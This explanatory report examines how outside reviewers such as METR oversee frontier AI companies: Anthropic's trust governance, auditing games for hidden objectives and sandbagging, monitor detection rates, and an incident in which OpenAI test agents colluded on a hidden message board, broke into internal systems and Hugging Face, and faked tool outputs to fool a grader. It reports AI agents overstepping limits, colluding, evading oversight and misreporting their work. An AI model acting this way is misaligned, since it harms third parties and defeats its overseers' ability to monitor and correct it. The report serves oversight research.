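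| What the company's directors weigh on safety | The mission only | Shareholders' interests, people the company affects, and its public purpose |
| Financial stake in the company | Close to $200 billion | None |
| Who else has power over the board | Investors cannot appoint directors | The founders control the election of the other directors |

One clear advantage of the trust over the charity is that its trustees have no endowment that grows with the company. But the trustees have less direct control over decisions about particular models. If they thought a release was too dangerous, they would have to persuade the directors they had chosen, or replace them. Those directors could also lawfully give some weight to shareholders' profits.

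The trust does use its power to appoint directors. For example, it chose Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. But when one of its directors resigned in May, it had still not named a replacement by early October. Before the planned share sale, Anthropic's board had seven seats, and the trust filled four of them (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). The vacancy left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Anthropic's chief executive could break a tie, so the trust's directors could not outvote management on their own.

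Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the trust as opaque and reports that it can stop company decisions. The account by loops suggests that this power is more limited. Anthropic must tell the trust in advance about certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, and the trust could then try to block them through its directors.

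### Who can overrule the trust

Anthropic's shareholders have always been able to bypass the trust. The original design let a large enough majority of them change it without the trustees' consent, which protected investors against trustees who behaved unreasonably. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, which relies on a language model to check its facts, puts the threshold at 85% of the votes before the share sale.

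Under Anthropic's new share structure, its seven founders will jointly hold a single Class F share with 50.1% of the vote on most shareholder matters. They cannot use it to choose the trust's directors. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote, the share follows the split among public shareholders, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Other employees will get Class E shares, which carry votes on only a few matters.

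Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. This may be safer than giving that power to outside investors, who might want to remove a trust that was costing them money. The Class F share pays no dividends, and each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their stake in Anthropic. But a check on management is weaker if management can override it with the support of its own staff. OpenAI's published agreements give its executives and employees no such right over the charity.

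The founders' share disappears if the company that holds it has fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. The trust has no expiry date, and Mowshowitz expects it to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. He thinks it looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its four current trustees are the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and a Harvard physicist. They may be good at choosing sensible directors, but they have less experience training AI models than Kolter and Christiano.

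In early October, neither the trust agreement nor a related voting agreement was public. When loops checked Anthropic's corporate charter, it contained no way for shareholders to override the trust, so the mechanism had to be in a document the public could not read. The voting agreement might also have limited whom the trust could appoint. The trust does not have to make public filings about its rules, though loops thought Anthropic might release both documents as part of the share sale.

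## Does deeper access change what reviewers find?

Every proposal for outside oversight assumes that people with more access will learn something important that a careful reader of public documents would miss. If they don't, the disputes over Slack messages and approved lists of employees matter much less, and companies could avoid considerable trouble and some risk of leaks. The best test would be to give several teams the same question but different access, then compare their answers. Researchers have done this with a model in which they had deliberately planted a fault.

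### A game with a known answer

Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a language model to pursue an objective that it would not disclose. The objective was to score well with reward models, the automated graders used in reinforcement learning. They trained it on fake documents describing made-up biases in these graders, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate. The model learned to write answers that fit the described biases, even when this made the answers worse for the user. The researchers then asked four teams that did not know the objective to find it.

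Three of the teams had the model's weights (the numbers that make up the network) and could search its training data. All three found the objective, the fastest in about 90 minutes. The fourth team could only prompt the model and did not find the objective.

Supporters of deep access would predict this result, but one team is a very small comparison group. That team may have been less skilled than the others, or unlucky. The successful teams also got both the weights and the data, so the result doesn't show which mattered more. The data probably helped a great deal, because the fake documents described the biases that the model had learned to exploit. An accidental fault would be unlikely to leave such a clear explanation in the data.

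Anthropic later cited this game, and a version in which AI systems did the auditing, as evidence that it could catch a misaligned model. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR found it unsurprising that auditors could catch behaviour so broad, common and easy to trigger, especially when they had the training data. METR thought the game revealed little about whether Anthropic would catch a rarer or more sophisticated fault. A team with only prompts would presumably do even worse on such a fault, but teams with full access might miss it too, in which case their access would have made no difference.

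### What a reviewer's questions turned up

Nobody knows the correct findings of a real review in advance, so the best available evidence is reviewers' own accounts of how private material affected their conclusions. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in summer 2025, private material mainly gave it better reasons to trust its own measurements. METR used AI to go through the model's reasoning, and its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says this detected many cases of cheating and helped establish that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered a checklist of the assumptions behind METR's analysis, which made METR more confident that its results were not misleading.

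That autumn, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR read Anthropic's unredacted report and a draft review of it by an internal team whose job is to challenge such arguments. It also saw sample data from Anthropic's alignment tests and the evidence behind an earlier decision that Opus 4 had not reached one of the company's capability thresholds. METR agreed that the risk was low.

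A careful reader of the public version could have reached much the same verdict on Opus 4. Anthropic had redacted little, and METR considered only two of the redacted items material to its assessment. One was an estimate of how much the computation behind Anthropic's models had grown, which METR could not verify. The other was a description of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4, which METR needed before it could agree that the verdict covered both models.

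METR's questions made more difference to one of the supporting arguments. Anthropic thought that a model with dangerous motives would probably reveal them somewhere in its written reasoning. That argument is weaker if training has taught the model to leave such things out. METR asked about this in its checklist, and Anthropic first answered that such training pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. It later published information about the problem in the system card for another model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

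A reader of the public report could have raised the same doubt, but probably couldn't have got Anthropic to check its training records. The discovery left METR less sure that Anthropic's tests would detect a model that had learned to misbehave without reasoning about it. METR still didn't change its verdict, partly because it thought Opus 4 was too limited to do much harm.

METR also tried to verify the checklist by interviewing employees who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal Slack and let METR contact them privately. METR had completed only one interview by the time it published, and found no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is a weak check, but a reader outside the company could not have conducted it.

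Preparing records for an outside reviewer can lead a company to find problems before the reviewer has read anything. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests, which it had found by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while staff were assembling transcripts to share with METR, they came across a set that the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how this led to a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The discovery came from gathering the records and did not depend on METR's expertise.

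### Two reviews in spring 2026

METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March, again with an unredacted copy and other private material. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) judged the evidence generally clear, although more analysis would have improved it in places. Anthropic sent a revised version about three weeks after the original. METR reviewed both and expected the public report to be updated to match the revision (METR, 2026). The revision is weaker evidence for deep access than the correction about training pressure, because a good critic of the public report might have prompted the same changes.

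The May review is harder for supporters of deep access to explain. In its February risk report, Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. It relied on nonpublic evidence, including internal research tests, monitoring for signs of faster progress, and a survey of how staff used the model. METR had seen some of this material through other work with the company, and Anthropic supplied more for the review.

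METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The survey was too small and its questions too coarse, and METR had found in earlier research that people's answers to such surveys are poorly calibrated. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR thought the argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it, which could also be dangerous.

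METR studied Anthropic's private case and would probably have disagreed with the company based on the evidence in the original report alone. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. METR's own evaluations suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do research and development in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated one.

But the absence of alarming reports is only informative after customers have used a model for a while, and they never use a model that the company keeps to itself. Public experience could reassure METR in May about a model released in February, but it came too late to help anyone decide whether to release the model.

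### Four companies at once

METR also ran an exercise that did not start from a company's own argument. For the Frontier Risk Report, it examined how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using AI agents internally between February 16 and March 16, 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, along with private information about what the models could do, how the company used and monitored them, and how fast its AI was improving.

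METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which of their private facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication and could comment, but METR did not need their approval to publish.

METR organised the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It asked what harmful actions the agents were capable of, whether they might attempt them, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them. The harm it considered was a rogue deployment, in which a group of agents keeps running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small one but could not have made it very hard to shut down.

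The access widened what METR could examine. Outsiders can test a public model's abilities, but they can't learn from it how well a company watches its agents, or whether an unreleased model has tried to deceive its users. The 44 incidents METR documented are facts of this kind. It is less clear how much these incidents changed METR's overall conclusion, because METR also used public models, system cards and published research, and there is no assessment based on those alone to compare it with.

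The public record of this exercise may also be incomplete. Until a company had approved the release of its private information, it could leave without anyone announcing it. All four stayed, but if one had left because METR found something embarrassing, the public would not have learned about the kind of case that best shows the value of access.

### A factor of two

In August 2026, Anthropic published a second risk report, covering February to July. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It kept its estimate of the risk from automated research at "low", but with less confidence, because its best tests had become too easy for its models.

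Internal evidence becomes more important as models become more capable. In 2025, METR could rely on the fact that Opus 4 was not very capable, which anyone with a set of hard tasks could check. Once a model's lack of ability is no longer an adequate argument for its safety, the case depends more on how the model was trained and how closely the company monitors it, and the evidence for both is inside the company.

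Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the misalignment section in October. They had only Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could assess the argument but not the records behind it. METR's review of the section on automated research, published on November 5, was by contrast part of a long investigation inside the company. It allows a direct comparison between what Anthropic told the public and what it told METR.

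Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) also quoted the company's statement that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code going into its products. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private report was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

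METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", and it was surely right, because someone who reads "not yet by a factor of 2" could easily imagine 1.3 or 1.5. Still, the public wording was not false, and Anthropic had a reason to say "not yet" because it suspected its estimate was too high.

The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at that number. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that to cross it, Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI doing the research, not from faster growth in computing power or other resources.

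METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This is the clearest case so far of private material giving outsiders a different picture from the public one, because readers of the public report would have thought the threshold was still some way off.

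### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's wider investigation, the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, ran from August 12 to October 29. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), it took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks. METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic also gave METR measurements from different stages of training, its own analyses of how much AI was speeding up the work, and forecasts for a future model.

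METR learned about the unreleased models by reading records and talking to people. It did not run them or ask to. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and midway through the review it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and improving capabilities. Even so, Brinsa reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations.

METR mainly wanted to know how fast Anthropic's models were improving compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. Its main published measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how quickly the score rose before and after October 2025.

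| What METR estimated | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, with other reasonable choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same comparison with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement, using all the evidence | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR |

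The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Most of the wider range comes from changing the assumed distribution of task difficulty, and METR said most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. At 1.1, there would be hardly any acceleration to explain. Anthropic's progress may also have been unusually slow before late 2025, which would make the later progress look faster.

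METR offered two explanations for why the figure was lower when all developers were included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been understated, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. The benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, and they measure well-specified tasks with gradable answers. Progress on open-ended work could be slower.

The published numbers therefore only loosely support "about twice as fast". Most of the team reached that estimate, relying partly on evidence that Anthropic did not let them publish.

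METR also tried to work out what caused the acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. METR was very unsure of that figure, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much AI was contributing.

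The interviews give some idea why. One researcher said people used to skip certain experiments because each took a day or two to set up, but with AI they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the faster progress. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and faster individual work doesn't necessarily speed up the company by the same amount. A researcher who sets up ten experiments in a day may still have to wait for computers to run them, and the ideas may be bad.

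METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. However, researchers described "signs of life", early indications that this could come soon. Reviewers could not have learned that from a benchmark score, so it is a fair example of what interviews add.

### What outsiders had already worked out

Some readers thought METR had confirmed the obvious. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, changed his views only slightly, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying that progress was speeding up and the public evidence seemed to support this. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, where AI systems build better AI systems.) Anthropic had already published an estimate of about 1.7 in the system card for one of its Haiku models. Adding the recent internal models raised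 it to about 1.9, a small change given how uncertain both figures are.

The internal models made more difference to the shape of the trend. They continued the faster trend after the jump Anthropic made with its Mythos model, which makes it much harder to argue that Mythos was a single big jump and that Anthropic otherwise carried on at the old pace. Mowshowitz had always doubted that argument but considered it a valid reading of the public models alone.

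A single jump and a lasting acceleration could produce the same score today but very different scores in a year, so anyone planning safety measures would want to know which had happened. Outsiders would eventually find out as Anthropic released more models. METR found out earlier, partly because Anthropic told it when each model had become available to most employees. METR could then place a model that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as the public ones.

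Informed people had also disagreed before METR published. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and Mowshowitz was surprised that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration either. Mowshowitz can fairly say that public evidence was enough to get the answer right. But other careful people reached a lower estimate from much the same evidence, and readers had no good way to tell who was right before METR's investigation.

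Cotra was among those who changed their minds. She works at METR but did not work on the project and did not see the redacted material. She called the assessment the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years and used its main figure to estimate how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers.

Cotra assumes that a model's capabilities depend on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the company's methods. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, all of the extra speed has to come from better methods. For example, if compute and better methods each used to provide half of the progress, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

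Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple economic model where labour and experiments matter equally, extra labour has diminishing returns, and labour must grow by the square of the desired speed-up. A two- to threefold improvement in methods would therefore take four to nine times as much research labour. Cotra raises this to about ten times, because good ideas get harder to find. That is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported.

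The match is less impressive than it looks, because Cotra says that substantially more or less than ten is plausible, and the staff polls were very informal. The calculation also assumes that AI caused most of the acceleration, and Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for believing this. If hiring explains more of the acceleration than METR thinks, AI must have contributed less. Outsiders can do a lot with one good number from inside a company, but here they have to take an important part of the calculation on trust.

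### Few cases and mostly one evaluator

METR carried out all of these real reviews, and most of them concerned Anthropic. METR may be unusually good at knowing what to ask for, so a less experienced evaluator might gain less from the same access. Anthropic may also be unusually willing to help. It investigated METR's question about training pressure and reported an answer that weakened its own case, while another company might have stuck with "negligible". But a company that keeps reviewers out could have more to hide, so deep access might reveal more there than it has at Anthropic.

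In its reviews of October 2025, May 2026 and November 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low or very low. Private material has so far changed METR's view of particular arguments and of how close Anthropic was to its own warning threshold, but it has not led METR to reject the company's main conclusion about risk. That could be because the conclusion was right each time. Three cases are too few to show how often deep access would expose a company that was badly wrong.

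Outside the auditing game, no second team was given the same question with only public material. METR could not serve as its own comparison group, because its staff could not reliably reconstruct what they would have thought without seeing inside material. The lower expectations that Greenblatt and others had before November come closest to a baseline, but they were individuals' forecasts, made at different times and without METR's methods.

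Before starting work inside a company, evaluators could write down their estimates and confidence based on public evidence alone, then publish them with the final assessment. This would allow a better comparison of their conclusions before and after deeper access, with little extra work. METR recommended a similar practice to Anthropic in 2025, suggesting that it make more predictions about its models' performance in advance so that surprises would be easier to notice.

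## What can viewing detect, and what does it miss?

A reviewer who can only read cannot see behaviour that no person or machine recorded. Broken promises usually show up in documents, where a careful reader has a good chance of catching them. A model that misbehaves during a recorded task also leaves evidence, which may be obvious once a reader opens the right transcript, but that transcript may be hard to find among millions of others. If a person or a model is hiding something, the record may be false, or the reviewer may never receive it.

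### Promises and written decisions

Viewing works best on paperwork. Not For Private Gain found gaps in OpenAI's commitments from public documents alone. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for judging when a model is safe to release, provides for a review at least once a year, but by September 2026 OpenAI had not changed the text for 17 months. The framework also calls for an update before any model reaches a "critical" level of capability. By that September, OpenAI had preliminarily judged that its next model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. It had promised the update in August but had not yet made it.

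A reviewer inside the company could find out more. In its framework, OpenAI promises a review and only a potential update, so it may have kept that promise by holding a review and changing nothing. The reviewer would know that a review should have left minutes or a memo, and could ask for them to confirm that it took place. It would also be informative if the company couldn't produce them.

Viewing would be more useful if companies produced more documentation. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, argues for requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Under such a rule, a reviewer could match each run to its document and read the reasons for going ahead. Judging those reasons would still require someone who understands training.

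### The odds of finding a rare case

Suppose a fraction p of a company's transcripts contain some kind of misbehaviour, and a reader opens n transcripts at random. Each has a 1 − p chance of being clean, so all n are clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing at least one case is therefore 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If one transcript in 10,000 contains the misbehaviour, a reader who opens 5,000 has about a 39% chance of seeing it. To reach 95%, the reader needs to open about 30,000. Both figures assume that the reader recognises every case. If they spot only half, the effective rate falls to one in 20,000, the chance with 5,000 transcripts drops to 22%, and the number needed for 95% doubles to about 60,000.

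Finding no misbehaviour in a sample of transcripts is weak evidence that there is none in the whole archive. A reader who finds none in 5,000 random transcripts can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 6 in 10,000. At that rate, an archive of 10 million transcripts could still contain up to about 6,000 cases.

Cases may also cluster. Suppose the 10 million transcripts come from 1,000 runs of 10,000 each, and all 1,000 cases of misbehaviour are in five of those runs. A reader who draws 5,000 transcripts at random from the whole archive still has a 39% chance of seeing at least one case, because clustering doesn't affect a random draw. But a company may find it easier to share a few runs than to open the whole archive. If the reader picks ten runs at random and opens 500 transcripts from each, the chance of including an affected run is only about 5%. A reader whose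 sample included an affected run would see about ten cases and overestimate the overall rate twentyfold.

The misbehaviour in the Hugging Face incident was concentrated in tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. There were 198 of these among the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, the cybersecurity test that the models were taking. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI found that these unsolved tasks accounted for 93% of the tasks its agents discussed with each other, which made an unsolved task about 47 times as likely as any other to come up. A reader who checked the scores first and started with the failures would have found the misbehaviour much sooner than one who sampled evenly across the test, because little was going wrong on most tasks.

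Even a few thousand transcripts may be too many for people to read. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with Redwood Research, covered about 1,300 transcripts from the incident, many of them millions of tokens (word fragments) long. The three investigators had six days at OpenAI, so they left most of the reading to AI agents and used roughly $400,000 worth of free model credits, or about $300 per transcript. At that rate, 30,000 transcripts would cost about $9 million, though METR's transcripts were unusually long and it went through them several times.

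The AI readers were also unreliable. One left out a large amount of data when drawing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They were often biased in favor of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with a harmless-looking description, and the AI reader's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The model doing the reading was GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack. METR didn't catch the model lying but wasn't confident it would have noticed any lies. Readers this unreliable may spot fewer than half the cases.

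### Ten thousand false alarms

Companies use automated monitors to choose which transcripts people review. In the same archive of 10 million transcripts with 1,000 real cases, a monitor might catch 80% of the real cases and wrongly flag 0.1% of everything else. It would flag 800 real cases and about 10,000 innocent transcripts, so only about 7% of its flags would be real. At ten minutes each, checking every flagged transcript would take 1,800 hours, roughly a year's work for one person. A reviewer who has just dismissed twenty false alarms may also be too quick to dismiss the next flag.

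This monitor is still a great help to an outside reviewer. A reviewer who opens about 40 of its flags at random has a 95% chance of seeing at least one real case, while the same chance would require opening 30,000 unfiltered transcripts. A reviewer with little time should therefore ask for the flags first, including those that staff dismissed.

A second monitor could check the first one's flags. If it kept 80% of the real cases and rejected 99% of the false alarms, 640 real cases and 100 false ones would remain, so 86% of the flags would be real. But the two monitors together would miss 360 of the original 1,000 cases. The true result would probably be worse, because a case subtle enough for one monitor to miss may well be missed by the other.

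A company can estimate how much its monitor catches by replaying past misbehaviour. OpenAI did this with a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging one action at a time, using a small set of internal tasks in which a model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. However, a company can only replay misbehaviour that somebody has already noticed, so this kind of test provides little evidence of how a monitor would handle something new.

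### What OpenAI's staff saw before the break-in

There was a lot of evidence in the Hugging Face incident, and it wasn't well hidden. OpenAI was running ExploitGym with reduced safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. It meant to keep the agents apart, but METR found that about 1,200 of them had communicated on an improvised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents had started leaving each other messages two months earlier, during training.

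| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff saw or did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | Left the first known message for other agents | No known response |
| Late May | Reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| June 26–27 | Gained administrator access to an internal service | A security tool raised an alert; responders traced it to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
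| July 4–7 | Overloaded the service until it failed | Responders found the administrator-level break-in, rebuilt the service and restarted cybersecurity tests |
| July 8 | Got back online and set up a new message board | No known response |
| July 11–13 | Broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems | No known response |
| July 16–17 | Continued to target OpenAI's own systems | Hugging Face announced a break-in; OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected |
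| July 19–21 | Gained administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | A security alert led staff to the agents; OpenAI connected them to Hugging Face on July 20 and told the public the next day |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. The clearest came on June 27. Responders knew that agents were using an internal service to pass messages and reach other parts of the network, but the test continued. On July 5, a new alert led responders to much more serious damage. They treated it as a security fault, closed the holes they knew about and let testing resume two days later. The leaders handling that response did not know that the agents' message board existed or why it mattered, although other staff had seen it in May and June.

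The company had most of the evidence but had not put it together. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log incidents of misbehaviour systematically. With a shared log, the people who decided to restart the tests in July might have seen the observations from May and June.

OpenAI also had monitors that read models' chains of thought. They covered many of its frontier training runs and most of its internal coding work but were not running on these evaluations, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI had used hindsight to improve how well its monitors spot this kind of behaviour. An alert also has to lead to the right decision, and the June 27 alert did not.

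OpenAI now requires this monitoring for all training and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. After the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This reverses what seems to have been the default in June, when the test kept running.

### What a viewer would have caught

An outsider reading ExploitGym transcripts during the second week of July would very probably have found the message board. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Even if there were 100,000, more than 1% of them used the board, so a random sample of 250 transcripts would have had a 95% chance of including one from an agent that had used it. The agents were also frank in their reasoning. Several wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and one argued for continuing because the task was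 impossible and its peers were doing it.

But the reviewer would have had to be reading at the right time, because only three days passed between the return of the message board and the break-in at Hugging Face. The reviewer would also have needed access to this particular test, and a scope covering only one training run, for example, would not have included it.

The file on the June 27 alert would have been a better opportunity, because it came two weeks before the break-in. A reviewer who read it and had also heard about the May observations could have asked why the test was still running. The reviewer might have misjudged the evidence as OpenAI's staff did, but a specialist in misaligned models would probably have worried more than an on-call security team did about agents secretly working together. The reviewer would then have had to persuade someone to stop the test. It isn't publicly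 known whether even the Safety and Security Committee had heard about these signs.

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how a reviewer can do good work and still miss the incident. OpenAI had told METR about some cases of the model misbehaving internally. METR took the fact that OpenAI had caught and disclosed these cases as a reassuring sign that it would also catch something worse. METR published that view on June 26, the same day that agents in an OpenAI test gained administrator access to the internal service. OpenAI did not discover the access for another nine days, so it could not have told METR.

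### Behaviour that nobody recorded

Even the transcripts METR eventually received had gaps. System resets had wiped an estimated 3–4% of the agents' activity after they found the message board, and some transcripts ended early. One agent noted in its reasoning that it saw messages it had written but did not remember sending. Agents also exchanged files on outside services, and the copy of the message board did not include those exchanges. METR thinks these gaps were small, and they probably don't change its account much.

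Reading is a much poorer way to find out what a model could do. Transcripts show how a model handled the tasks people gave it, so a dangerous skill that nobody has tested may not appear in them. METR's investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Running the main model in new situations would be the natural way to find out, but METR could not query it. OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't either, because it had cut off access to the model after the incident.

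Viewing can also miss weak points in the defences around a model, because these may go unrecorded until someone attacks the defences, as METR and Redwood Research did at OpenAI.

### True records that mislead

An accurate record can still mislead a reader. Cheating distorted METR's time estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol even more than its estimate for GPT-5.4. The Sol estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR did not consider either figure a robust measurement. A reader who saw only one of them would not know how much it depended on how METR counted cheating.

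A model that recognises a test creates a more basic problem. Its transcript may show good behaviour, but it shows only how the model behaves when it thinks someone is checking. Apollo's finding that GPT-5.5 often suspected it was in an alignment test has already raised this worry, and METR also saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason a good deal about its test environment.

The agents in the Hugging Face incident went further and tried to falsify the record. They had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that an automated grader would check their transcripts to see whether they had solved the task as intended. They spent days trying to fool this check, although OpenAI's version did not include it. METR found fake tool results in at least 96 of its transcripts, about 7%. In these, an agent appeared to run a command and receive its output, but the output was made up.

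All the fakes that METR found were small experiments and easy to spot once it knew to look. However, its first scan for deception had missed them, and a later scan designed to find them still missed at least one agent's. METR can't rule out subtler fakes. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding. OpenAI may mean that the agents never altered the stored logs, but a log can accurately record an output that was already false.

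The agents were trying to fool the grader and rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. METR found only weak signs that they reasoned about how to avoid human detection. But the agents showed that they would try to doctor a transcript if they expected someone to judge them by it, and reviewers judge agents by their transcripts.

### Models that hide what they can do

Sandbagging is especially hard to see in a transcript, because a deliberate mistake can look like an honest one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which the UK AI Security Institute tested this. One team trained five models, and a second team of auditors had to work out which ones were sandbagging. Two of the models did worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three performed honestly but could have odd habits, such as overusing double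 negatives, to confuse the auditors.

In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours. They could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, simple detectors for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. They classified only one of the five models correctly: they missed one sandbagger and wrongly accused all three honest models of sandbagging. In the second phase, they had another 80 hours and could also train the models, and they classified two correctly.

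Reading transcripts did not expose the sandbaggers because they had learned to give the kinds of wrong answers that a weaker model gives. The auditors had done better in a practice game, in which the other team made little effort to fool them, but they still missed one sandbagger.

The most effective method was to train a model on a single correct answer to a test question. This restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. It sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging, so an improvement did not prove sandbagging. The method is therefore better for removing sandbagging than for detecting it, and a reviewer with only viewing access could not use it.

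The game may exaggerate the problem for today's models. The first team trained its models directly to sandbag, so the models did not need to reason about it in writing. A model that learned to sandbag on its own might reveal this in its chain of thought, but it might also hide it more cleverly. Taylor and colleagues had only ten models across the two games and one team of auditors, so they could not estimate how often auditors would succeed in general.

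### Reasons that the model leaves out

Chains of thought were the best evidence in the Hugging Face incident, but they can omit what determined a model's answer. Anthropic researchers reported in 2025 that when they slipped a hint into a question, reasoning models often used it without mentioning it. Someone reading those transcripts would have seen a plausible explanation that left out the hint.

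The Hugging Face agents were unusually open in their reasoning, possibly because they did not expect the grader to read it. They worked hard to fake their actions but made no apparent effort to disguise their reasoning. METR suspects this is related to OpenAI's policy of trying not to train models on their chains of thought, which is meant to avoid teaching models to hide their intentions.

OpenAI has not always kept to that policy. In May 2026, it disclosed that it had accidentally graded the chains of thought of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, during training, according to the news post *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training*. OpenAI said it had found no clear sign that this made the models harder to monitor. A reviewer would still want to know about such a mistake before trusting those models' reasoning.

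METR said that it might become more worried if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because they could have learned to evade detection. It noted that in one incident OpenAI had reported, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. An ordinary evaluation before release can't distinguish a model that has improved from one that has become better at hiding misbehaviour. Reading training records might help, but it couldn't completely settle the question.

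### How much did the reviewer not see?

A reviewer can check whether the records they receive are accurate, but checking whether any are missing is much harder. METR managed to check for missing records at OpenAI, and the result changed its report.

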